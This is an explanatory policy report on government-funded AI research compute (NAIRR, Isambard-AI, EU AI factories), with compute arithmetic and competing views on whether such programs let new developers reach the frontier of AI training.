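# Public research compute programs and entry to frontier AI development

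## What public research compute is and what a frontier model needs

Public research compute is AI computing capacity that a government pays for or arranges and shares among many users, who apply for time on it. The best-known programs are the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the European Union's AI factories. Their users are mostly university researchers and small companies, and small companies can use the British and European machines for free.

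Governments run these programs for several reasons, including better science, more trained specialists and less dependence on foreign cloud companies. A more ambitious hope is that shared machines will let new organisations train frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best capability available at the time. Only a few companies train such models today. Whether public compute can increase that number depends largely on how much compute the programs provide and how much a frontier model needs.

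### What computing power does in training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. The parameters start at random values. During training, the developer feeds in text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and the model predicts each next token. The training software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

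All of this is arithmetic, and the unit for it is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the corrections takes about four more. That gives a rule of thumb for the size of a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N counts only the parameters used. Larger models trained on more text predict better, and the improvement is regular enough that developers can forecast much of it before the run. So the leading developers keep raising both N and D, and doubling both quadruples the cost of the compute.

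A frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and cost is one of several barriers to newcomers. One developer needs thousands of chips at the same time for weeks or months, connected by a network fast enough for them to exchange corrections constantly. The developer also runs many experiments before the final training run, which produces the released model, and these experiments can use more computing time than the final run. A newcomer has to pay for all of this before it has anything to sell. An established developer can draw on revenue or on investors who have seen its last model, or it may belong to a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, which describes the Isambard-AI machine the university operates, argues for public provision on the grounds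 that many companies cannot compete without infrastructure on this scale and many start-ups go abroad to grow.

Besides compute, a frontier developer needs data, experienced engineers and the money to serve a model to its users, and a public machine meets at most the need for compute.

### How to read the numbers

Programs usually grant time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour, and a project's allocation is the amount of time it is granted. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes several access routes, including Gateway, which offers first-time users up to 10,000 GPU-hours, or 100 chips for about four days.

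Turning GPU-hours into FLOP takes two more numbers. The first is the chip's peak speed. Nvidia rates the GH200, the chip in Isambard-AI, at just under one petaflop (10^15 operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, the number format in which developers have done most of their training. The second is utilisation, the share of that peak which a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 30 to 40 percent is common. At 40 percent, the Gateway award comes to

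10,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

By the rule above, that would be enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 2.4 trillion tokens. A research group could learn a lot from such a model, though it would be tiny by 2026 standards.

Government announcements tend to use a different unit, the AI exaflop (10^18 operations a second), which needs more careful interpretation. The University of Bristol lists Isambard-AI at over 21 exaflops of AI performance from 5,448 chips, or about 3.9 petaflops a chip. That is roughly four times the chip's 16-bit peak. Switching to 8-bit numbers, which are coarser and quicker to process, doubles the figure. A feature called sparsity doubles it again by letting the chip skip half of the numbers when they are zero, while the manufacturer still counts the skipped operations. Some developers now train partly in 8-bit,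 so they can benefit from the first doubling, but sparsity rarely helps in training. In ordinary 16-bit training at 40 percent utilisation, the whole machine would sustain about 2 exaflops, a tenth of the advertised figure.

Exaflop figures are also hard to compare between machines. JUPITER, the EU's fastest supercomputer, at Jülich in Germany, uses the same GH200 chip as Bristol's machine. EuroHPC JU (2025), the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy such machines, put it at about 24,000 chips and up to 80 exaflops, or 3.3 petaflops a chip, compared with 3.9 at Bristol. UKAEA's *SUNRISE* describes a British fusion-research machine with 672 AMD chips and 6.76 exaflops, or 10 petaflops a chip. Much of that gap is real, because AMD's MI355X is newer and has about two and a half times the GH200's 16-bit speed. But the MI355X reaches 10 petaflops both in 8-bit with sparsity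 and in 4-bit without it, and the exaflop figure alone is not enough to tell which was used.

A better measure is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the total speed of a given set of chips. The GH200 has an H100-family graphics processor and counts as roughly one. Isambard-AI is therefore about 5,400 H100-equivalents and JUPITER about 24,000, while Sunrise's 672 AMD chips count as about 1,700. The measure ignores memory and networking, which also affect how fast a large model trains, but it allows public and private clusters to be compared.

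World supercomputer rankings are a poor measure of capacity for frontier AI. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER stood fifth on the TOP500 list in November 2026. That list ranks machines by the 64-bit arithmetic used in traditional scientific simulation, at which Isambard-AI reaches around 200 petaflops, a hundredth of its AI figure. Owners also enter the list voluntarily, and the largest AI companies mostly leave their clusters out. A high rank therefore shows that a machine is large among scientific computers, but not how it compares with the clusters of frontier developers.

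### Research access, below-frontier training and frontier entry

"Access to compute" can mean at least three things. Research access is enough computing time to study, test or adapt existing models, but not to train a large one. Below-frontier training means building one's own model from scratch at a scale well short of the leading developers'. Frontier entry means a new organisation becomes able to train a frontier model.

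These awards differ greatly in size. A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours gives research access. The UK government's *AI open access call* let applicants request up to 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, 140 times as much. By the same arithmetic, that is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a 20-billion-parameter model on roughly 17 trillion tokens, with nothing left for experiments. That would be a serious training run, but still far below the frontier.

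The dispute over public compute is about whether it helps new developers reach the frontier. Hardly anyone doubts that free time on thousands of chips helps people who would otherwise have none, but those who claim that it opens up frontier development often cite evidence of this more modest benefit. The University of Bristol says that the UK's Sovereign AI programme, which gives the companies it funds dedicated time on Isambard-AI, is "effectively lowering the barrier to entry for frontier AI development". The uses it then lists include protein modelling for the British Heart Foundation, a search for skin-tone bias in skin-cancer apps, fine-grained pollution maps, the tracking of sick cattle and research on the security of AI agents. It also lists training British language models that cover Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish, which is closer to model development. These projects may well be worth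 the money, but none is an example of a new developer reaching the frontier.

The same shift occurs in the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, then the minister for AI, said the investment would give British innovators "the tools to compete with the biggest players", and gave as examples diagnosing illness earlier and preparing for extreme weather. At JUPITER's inauguration, EuroHPC JU quoted Thomas Lippert, director of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, as saying that the most complex AI models could now be trained. Even if the hardware could train them, one user would have to occupy most of the machine for months, which shared access is meant to prevent.

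EU documents draw the distinction more carefully. interface, a European think tank on technology policy, describes the AI factories as a subsidised entry point to medium to large-scale compute for researchers, small firms and start-ups. But EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) assigns "large-scale frontier AI training" to the planned AI gigafactories, which are much larger sites under industrial leadership.

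### Champion-focused policy

A champion-focused policy concentrates state money, contracts or computing power on one or a few chosen national developers. The rationale is the cost of training. If one competitive model would take most of what a country can spend, dividing the sum among fifty teams may produce only models that nobody uses. Shared compute is proposed as the opposite approach, because it spreads the scarcest input among many applicants and the government doesn't have to decide in advance which company should win.

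One machine can serve both policies. AIRR allocates time on Isambard-AI through open calls, while Sovereign AI, which has £500 million of government funding, reserves time there for companies in its own portfolio. Small firms can get time through either route, but the UK government's rules for the open access call don't allow them to use both. The two approaches differ in who chooses the users and how many there are.

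### The programs in late 2026

Unlike the other programs, NAIRR is mainly a broker. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024 to match researchers with computing time, data and models from other organizations, so a single chip count for NAIRR would mean little. In 2025, NSF said that 14 federal agencies and 28 private and nonprofit partners were behind it. Government Executive (2026) reported that the pilot, once due to expire in January 2026, was becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. The funding for this change is modest. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts it at $35 million over five years, for an operations center that will run a portal, train users and coordinate the owners of the machines.

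Britain's public research hardware has just changed. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), lists about 5,448 Nvidia chips at Isambard-AI and about 1,024 Intel chips at Dawn, the Cambridge machine, as of April 2026, both unchanged since July 2025. The government had promised to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold as early as spring 2026. The new machine, Zenith, entered early access in August. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight AMD MI355X chips in each node, the building block of the system, but gives no total. Cambridge University Hospitals reports that Zenith replaces Dawn, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* now names only Isambard-AI and Zenith, so adding Dawn's chips to Zenith's would overstate current capacity.

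The EU has more AI Factory sites than working machines. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* counts 19 factories and 13 "antennas", smaller national offices that give remote access to a factory's machine. EuroHPC JU (2025) selected the last six factories only in October 2025, and most of those still had to acquire a computer. The French company Bull won the contract for LUMI-AI, the €387 million machine for the Finnish factory, in September 2026, according to Kelly's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (2026). In July 2026 EuroHPC JU listed France's Alice Recoque among 12 supercomputers already deployed, but in November it expected the machine to arrive in 2027. EU Retail Platform's *EU expands network of AI Factories, strengthening its ‘AI Continent’ ambition* (2025) puts total funding from the EU and participating countries at more than €2.6 billion. JUPITER alone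 cost €500 million, half from the EU and half from Germany, according to IT Pro's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer, Jupiter, is now live*.

| Program | Who runs it | Chips | Public money | Who may apply | Status in late 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR | NSF, with an operations center in San Diego | Partners' machines | $35 million over five years for the center | US researchers and educators | Pilot becoming permanent | NSF; Bruch |
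| UK: Isambard-AI (AIRR) | University of Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | Over about £350 million by 2030, with Dawn | UK researchers, small and medium firms | In full service | UK government; Narayan |
| UK: Cambridge (AIRR) | University of Cambridge | Dawn: 1,024 Intel chips (April 2026); Zenith: AMD MI355X, eight per node | £36 million for the expansion | As for Isambard-AI | Zenith in early access; replaces Dawn | UK government; University of Cambridge |
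| EU: AI factories | EuroHPC JU and host countries | Varies by site; JUPITER about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | More than €2.6 billion | Start-ups, small firms, researchers | 19 sites chosen, several machines still to come | EuroHPC JU; EU Retail Platform |

A government can provide public compute without owning chips. Under the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026), small and medium firms could apply for up to £400,000 per project in credits with commercial cloud providers. India subsidises time on chips that private companies own, and Canada combines public machines with help toward small firms' computing bills. Switzerland's approach is closer to Britain's use of Isambard-AI. Its national supercomputing centre runs one large machine, Alps, on the same GH200 chip. Japan has a public machine, ABCI, and also pays for computing time for selected model developers. South Korea has supplied chips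 to the winners of a national competition to build foundation models, so a single program both provides public compute and chooses which developers to back.

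## The main views on what public compute does to frontier entry

Some people who write about public compute think shared machines open frontier AI development to new developers. Others think the programs are far too small to do that. A third group thinks the programs mostly benefit the leading companies, and a fourth thinks they shouldn't be judged by whether they enable frontier entry. Some people and institutions hold more than one of these views.

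### Shared compute opens the field

Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource* dates the argument to late 2019, when Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, co-directors of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), called on the US government to create a National Research Cloud. They explained their reasons in March 2020 in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource*. Google had just used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, Meena, and only a handful of companies could afford such projects. Li and Etchemendy wanted the government to give academics affordable computing time and access to large government datasets, such as Medicare records.

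Etchemendy and Li were thinking mainly of universities when they called for a national research cloud. In Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020), Etchemendy gave the example of someone at a college in Kansas who had no way to do this kind of AI research. In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li cited an estimate that OpenAI had used $5 million to $10 million of computing to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. No US university had ready access to that much. She proposed spending $1 billion to $10 billion a year on the cloud.

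Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Bob Work, who together led a national commission on AI that backed the plan, soon gave it a wider purpose. They hoped the cloud would remove barriers to entry and spread AI development beyond elite universities and big technology companies (Synced, 2020).

Congress then ordered the creation of the NAIRR Task Force to plan the resource. The task force's January 2023 report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, with $750 million of new investment every two years to keep the equipment current. The task force also wanted at least one supercomputer able to train models with a trillion parameters. This was an ambitious target by parameter count, since GPT-3 had 175 billion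 and the largest models the task force listed had 1.6 and 1.75 trillion.

The task force linked compute to competition. Private investment in AI had more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, yet the number of new companies had fallen, and leading researchers were leaving universities for a few rich corporations. But its plan was poorly suited to a company trying to reach the frontier. Start-ups would count among the main users only if they held a federal small-business research grant or something similar. The budget assumed an average user would need about as much computing as a typical scientist on an existing supercomputer, or roughly $53,000 per person over six years by the task force's figures.

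NAIRR has received much less funding than its task force proposed. The task force budgeted $370 million over six years for the body that would run NAIRR day to day. The operations center has $35 million over five years, about a tenth as much.

The claim about entry is more direct in Britain. The University of Bristol bases its claim about frontier development on the Sovereign AI package, which gives companies investment, computing time and help from engineers at the university's supercomputing centre. Hazell (2026), who manages user engagement at the centre, adds in *UK Sovereign AI* that British start-ups can use the centre's machines when commercial cloud services would be too expensive for them.

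Supporters rarely spell out how computing time would turn into a new frontier developer. Pieced together, the argument runs like this:

1. A university group or young company with no machine of its own gets time on a public one.
2. The group trains people and builds a first model, well below the frontier.
3. The model persuades private investors that the same people could do much more with more money.
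4. The investors pay for chips on a commercial scale, and the company trains a frontier model on them.

In *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*, the European Commission presents the work of Dragon LLM, a company that used the public supercomputers Leonardo and JUPITER, as proof that Europe can design and train its own AI systems.

This is the strongest form of the argument, because the public machine only has to be big enough for a team to show what it can do, and private investors then pay for the frontier run. But the later steps are much less certain than the early ones. People who learn to train large models on a public machine can take better-paid jobs at the existing frontier companies, and the task force counted a flow of trained graduates into companies as one of NAIRR's benefits. Investors would also have to commit hundreds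 of millions of dollars or more to a team that had trained only small models.

Some people would have the state build AI itself, without the private investors. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University, calls this "public AI". Under the group's definition, which the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood quotes in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, government would own and operate parts of the AI industry, such as cloud infrastructure, data and model development, and would regulate private companies much like utilities. If such a project reached the frontier, the government would be the new entrant.

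According to *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, the British think tank Common Wealth also wants the public to own AI itself and so decide how people develop and use it. The study also shows that people use the term "public AI" loosely. For the Mozilla Foundation, it means open shared resources, attention to people the market serves badly, and applications that companies neglect. A government could do all of that without training a frontier model.

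The Vanderbilt paper predicts that a public developer would benefit from "more affordable mission-driven staff". In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) replied that no such staff exist in AI, given what Meta and OpenAI pay. He also thought that the public sector could not build these systems without private partners. Salaries are also a problem for investor-funded start-ups, although they can offer their engineers shares.

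### The programs are too small

Most of those who think public programs are too small first point to the gap in spending. Brussels Signal's *Europe’s unbreakable dependency on American AI* (2026) puts the combined planned AI infrastructure spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at around $650 billion for 2026. At that rate, the four companies would spend the $375 million a year that the NAIRR task force requested for resources in about five hours. Much of their money goes on serving customers rather than training models, but even if only a tenth went on training, they would spend the task force's annual figure on training in about two days.

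The gap has also grown quickly. In 2020, Li and Etchemendy cited a $1.5 million project as an example of what academics could no longer afford. According to ICTworks' *Sovereign AI Is a Nvidia Sales Channel Using Development Language*, GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and one GPT-5 training run reportedly cost $500 million. Governments have tended to buy computers too slowly to keep up. Davies and Vipra note that procurement for traditional public supercomputers often took more than five years. Isambard-AI went from funding to full operation in under two years, so long delays are avoidable, but even hardware bought quickly becomes outdated.

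Researchers at Stanford, where the call for a research cloud began, wrote in a late 2024 policy brief that no university in the world could build a frontier system on a par with industry (quoted in Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center*). They saw this as a reason for public concern because companies may neglect research that has no obvious commercial use.

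More chips would leave other barriers in place. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, objects to the EU's plans on the grounds that compute is necessary to reach the frontier, but Europe has little reason to expect that more of it will be enough. Skilled people are scarce as well as expensive. The officials and experts Davies and Vipra interviewed reported a particular shortage of people who can connect large numbers of chips and make software run efficiently on them. Large companies also hold much of the best data. An allocation of public compute would also have to cover a developer's experiments as well as its final training run.

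After training a model, a developer has to earn enough to pay for the next one. *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) uses the German translation company DeepL as an example. DeepL trained its own models, beat Google Translate in accuracy assessments and made a selling point of keeping customers' data on its own servers. In April 2026 it told customers that it would also start using Amazon's cloud. Kaltheuner and Saari think it had little choice, because multinational customers want the same fast service everywhere, Amazon has data centers around the world, and many of those customers already buy their software through Amazon. Public compute only helps with training a competitive model, which DeepL had already done.

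The usual counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the frontier with much less computing power than its American rivals. The Oxford Internet Institute cites it in arguing that Europe should fund research projects that work with deliberately limited resources, in the hope of finding more efficient methods. The institute concedes that limits often just push people toward worse substitutes.

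AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) argues that DeepSeek changes less than it seems to. Improving on the best models still takes enormous amounts of compute. Many people also believe that DeepSeek "distilled" OpenAI's o1, meaning it trained its own model on o1's outputs. If so, DeepSeek's low costs depended partly on OpenAI's heavy spending. Companies with far more chips can also adopt DeepSeek's efficient methods. DeepSeek is good evidence that a developer can get near the frontier while spending less than the leaders, but it is weaker evidence for shared public compute, because it grew out of a hedge fund that had bought its own chips and didn't need to apply for time on shared ones.

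### Public programs strengthen incumbents

In October 2021, while the NAIRR task force was collecting comments, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) urged it to abandon the idea of shared infrastructure. They predicted that the government would have to license the computing from the large technology companies, because nobody else could build and run it. They argued that the program would therefore pay those companies to expand, even though it was meant to offset their power. Researchers would depend on the companies for software as well as hardware, since they supply many of the tools that shape how people do AI research. Regulators would also find it harder to restrain companies that the government's own research relied on.

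Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, was blunter in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, calling the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". The list of supporters gave critics some reason for suspicion. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sat on Schmidt's commission. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) names Amazon's cloud division and Google among the bill's backers, and a Google Cloud vice president was a member of the task force. Etchemendy had told the journal *Science* that it would be a huge mistake for the government to build its own supercomputer center, because the center would be obsolete within a few years.

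AI Now and Data & Society wanted the money spent on scholarships, research on AI's social effects and ways for the public to oversee the technology. They questioned whether society wanted large AI systems at all, and they were not asking for a better way to create frontier developers. Someone who does want more frontier developers can still accept their warning about suppliers.

Stanford researchers replied in The Hill that such objections were "mistaken". They also disagreed with free-market critics, who thought the government should leave it to private companies to provide academics with cloud credits. AI Now continued to criticize NAIRR after the pilot opened. Its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, doubted in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) that NAIRR would deliver the democratic access its supporters promised.

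In 2021, AI Now and Data & Society saw no way, in the short or medium term, for institutions meaningfully separate from the big platforms to provide computing on the necessary scale. That prediction has turned out about half right. Bristol and Jülich now run large machines themselves, which are enough for a great deal of research but may not be enough for frontier work. The prediction fits NAIRR better, because NAIRR relies heavily on partners. Even there, the money did not flow only to the companies. Davies and Vipra report that the pilot combined $30 million of federal funding with $80 million in private contributions, although a company that donates cloud credits may also hope to win customers.

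Governments that own their machines depend on chip suppliers instead of cloud companies. Isambard-AI and JUPITER both use Nvidia chips, and ICTworks dismisses sovereign AI, the effort by countries to control their own AI, as a sales channel for Nvidia. Davies and Vipra argue more carefully that a government that insists on buying hardware specifically for AI has few sellers to choose from, which weakens its bargaining position. If it hands out vouchers for commercial cloud services instead, it may subsidise the companies that already dominate the market. They still think public compute can be worthwhile if governments attach conditions, such as open publication of results, and also act against concentration in the cloud market.

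The newest form of the argument concerns what happens to a model after training. *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026) uses the phrase "handover blindness" in its subtitle. Kaltheuner and Saari explain that officials concentrate on the training run, which happens once on a public machine. Customers then use the model every day, which requires fast, reliable computing near them. European cloud companies offer too little of this, so a model that taxpayers helped to train may end up on servers belonging to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Those companies collect the hosting revenue and can put it into the next generation of AI. A larger public machine would not solve this, because it would only produce larger models that need hosting.

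This is a good argument that public compute may fail to reduce dependence on the cloud companies, but it is less relevant to frontier entry. Anthropic and OpenAI both became frontier developers while relying on cloud companies for capital and compute, so a newcomer could do the same. Almost any successful AI developer will strengthen the incumbent cloud companies, but a new one would still compete with the incumbent frontier developers, even if it rented Amazon's servers.

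Another criticism concerns who gets the computing time. Davies and Vipra warn that public machines may keep serving a small set of researchers and businesses that already know how to use them. If most of the useful time goes to companies that a government has chosen to fund, such as those in Sovereign AI, public compute becomes part of champion-focused policy and can do little to offset it.

### Frontier entry is the wrong test

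Simon McIntosh-Smith directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs Isambard-AI. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, compared Isambard-AI's roughly 5,500 chips with the more than 220,000 that Anthropic can use at a single site in Tennessee. McIntosh-Smith knew about the gap and didn't seem to mind, telling Olson that "you can still build something that's good enough."

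Olson gives the example of a bank that wants summaries of its internal reports and has little use for a model that can do advanced mathematics. Cosine, a start-up that uses Isambard-AI, is training a model that such customers could run on their own servers and fall back on if they lost access to an American one. Customers did lose access in June 2026, when the US government briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most powerful models. Hazell writes that Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer. A weaker domestic model could have handled many ordinary tasks, though not the hardest work, and a country doesn't need a frontier developer to have such a model.

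The remark fits badly with some other statements from Bristol, including the university's claim about frontier entry. Hazell also calls the model that Cosine is training a "frontier coding model", while arguing that Britain's advantage does not lie in outspending Silicon Valley. "Frontier" seems to mean little more than "advanced" in some of these statements, which makes the claim about entry much easier to satisfy.

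Others see science as the main purpose of public compute. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who helped design the proposed research cloud, talks in Stanford Law School's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National Research Cloud* about shifting AI research back toward long-term, academic and non-commercial work. That goal is closer than frontier entry to what Li and Etchemendy asked for in 2020. Davies and Vipra found that most existing programs mainly serve researchers, and that most researchers and start-ups need a small cluster of chips for development work rather than a giant machine. McIntosh-Smith defends free access to Isambard-AI on similar grounds, saying that charging users would displace some socially valuable projects.

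*US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) would leave the most demanding models to industry, which produced more than 90 percent of the notable models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2025. Klosowski argues that universities and hospitals know which questions matter in a laboratory or on a ward and can test whether a model works there, so public programs should help them pool computing power and learn from each other's data. He has a stake in this, since he founded a venture that works on shared AI infrastructure.

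Public compute could also support safety research. The task force listed auditing, testing and AI safety among the fields that NAIRR could help. Hazell reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. But researchers who move from company machines to government ones become dependent on government. Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that such programs need safeguards to protect researchers' independence from both government and companies.

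Olson raises the objection to "good enough" that a British bank can already download a capable Chinese model and run it itself. She answers that a bank can influence what a domestic model learns, and that the same public machine lets scientists work on cancer vaccines. The second point is an argument for funding science, and would hold even if nobody trained a language model in Bristol.

Public compute may also fail to offset policy that favors national champions. A program can produce excellent science and useful models for banks, and deserve its budget, while the same few companies continue to train every frontier model.

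### Where the views part

Six questions separate these views, and evidence can go a long way toward settling the first five.

- How large are public machines now? For the chain from computing time to private investment to work, one team has to be able to get enough time to train a model that investors take seriously. Direct entry would require enough for a frontier run, plus the experiments before it.
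- Will planned machines catch up? The fair comparison for a machine due in 2030 is with the frontier models of 2030, whose training will probably cost far more than today's.
- Who gets the time? Thousands of small allocations to academics would suit a program for science. A program for new developers would have to give a few teams very large allocations for months.
- What have users built? The most direct evidence of entry would be a company that trained its first model on a public machine, raised private money on the strength of it and then moved toward the frontier.
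- Do chosen firms gain most? If companies that already have state backing or rich investors take most of the large allocations, the programs add little to the number of possible entrants.
- What is the compute for? Figures can show what a program gives up when it reserves a machine for one developer. They can't show whether a possible new frontier company is worth more than the research that would have used the same chips.

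## How far today's public machines go toward a frontier training run

Four numbers determine how much training a machine can do:

C = n × p × u × t

C is the total FLOP, n the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip in operations a second, u the utilisation and t the time in seconds. For Isambard-AI, n is 5,448 and p is 9.89 × 10^14, the GH200's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, a full year gives

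5,448 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That year contains at most 47.7 million GPU-hours, assuming that the machine never stops for maintenance and that one developer has all of it. Large runs are at least possible on the hardware. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes a machine meant to serve both people who need a single chip for an hour and those who need "thousands of GPUs for training for months".

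A year of computing on Isambard-AI would be worth roughly $70 million to $140 million at the rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

### The size and cost of a frontier run

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing behind AI models, lists Grok 4 as the largest training run known in 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025. The whole of Isambard-AI would need more than seven years to do the same amount of training. A grant of one million GPU-hours, which is very large for a public program, provides about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or less than 0.3 percent of the run.

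Training Grok 4 would take about 350 million GPU-hours on this kind of chip. At Denain and Wu's prices, that run would cost between $500 million and $1.1 billion.

xAI has not published a figure for Grok 4's training compute, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. At 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the run would take Isambard-AI four and a half years. Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could at best halve the time. But 40 percent utilisation is generous to the public machine. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and software rewards the good ones. Generating all those attempts uses the chips inefficiently, and developers now do a lot of it. At 20 percent utilisation,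 Grok 4 would take Isambard-AI nearly 15 years.

A developer can have a frontier model without matching the largest training run, though. Epoch AI estimates that several other models, including some of Anthropic's from 2025, used much less compute. The table shows how long each would take to train if one developer had all of Isambard-AI or all of JUPITER, at 40 percent utilisation.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Whole of Isambard-AI | Whole of JUPITER |
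|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 months | 1 month |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25 | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 9 months | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2 years | 6 months |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | 7 years | 20 months |

Epoch AI labels its figures for the two Claude 4 models speculative. It estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take Isambard-AI between two months and a year and a half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the best models in the world when Anthropic released it in February 2025. A public machine devoted entirely to one team could have done a final training run of that size in a reasonable time.

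Comparisons with models from early 2025 are now out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, which would take Isambard-AI 37 years and JUPITER eight. By December 2026 the figure would be close to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 72 years on Isambard-AI. The same growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's smaller run gives about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP by December, or over nine years on Isambard-AI and a little over two on JUPITER.

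These are extrapolations that nobody outside the companies can check well. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that there is little data on the training of closed frontier models after early 2025. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027 (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). If the fivefold trend held, someone would have reached that threshold around the end of 2025, but a company could do so without disclosing it.

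JUPITER could reach a lower threshold, 10^26 FLOP, in four months, and Isambard-AI could reach it in about 18. Epoch AI dates the first model above that threshold to February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. On that projection, a newcomer that reached 10^26 FLOP in 2027 would have trained a large model, but many others of that size would already exist.

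### Why a longer run doesn't solve the problem

A smaller machine can make up for its size by running for longer, but only up to a point, because the frontier advances during the run. Epoch AI estimates the longest worthwhile run by weighing extra training time against what a developer would gain by starting later, with better methods, cheaper chips and a bigger budget.

A simpler version of that calculation applies the limit to a public machine. Suppose a machine of fixed speed trains one model for T years. The compute used to train the model grows in proportion to T, while the largest run in the world grows by a factor of 5^T. The finished model's share of the frontier is therefore proportional to T ÷ 5^T. This share peaks when T is 1 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.62 years (seven and a half months), and training for longer leaves the model further behind the frontier.

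Jackson (2025), in *UK’s Most Powerful Supercomputer, the Isambard-AI, Goes Live*, reported the launch of the full machine in July 2025, the same month that xAI released Grok 4. If Bristol had given one developer the entire machine at launch for the optimal length of time, the developer would have finished a training run of about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2026. On the fivefold trend, the largest run would by then have reached about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, so the Isambard-AI run would have used about 3 percent of the frontier's compute. A run on JUPITER starting on the same date would have reached about 14 percent.

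A model trained with 3 percent of the compute of a frontier run can be much better than that number suggests, because performance improves slowly as compute rises and some developers use their compute far better than others. According to the calculation, though, training for longer can't make up for having a smaller machine.

### What the United States has

The US resource is harder to put into the formula because it is a collection of other organizations' machines. The only published total is from 2024. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, added up the six computing resources available to the NAIRR pilot that April and got 3.77 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. CSET equated this with about 5,000 H100s, but at the chip speed used here for Isambard-AI, it would be closer to 3,800.

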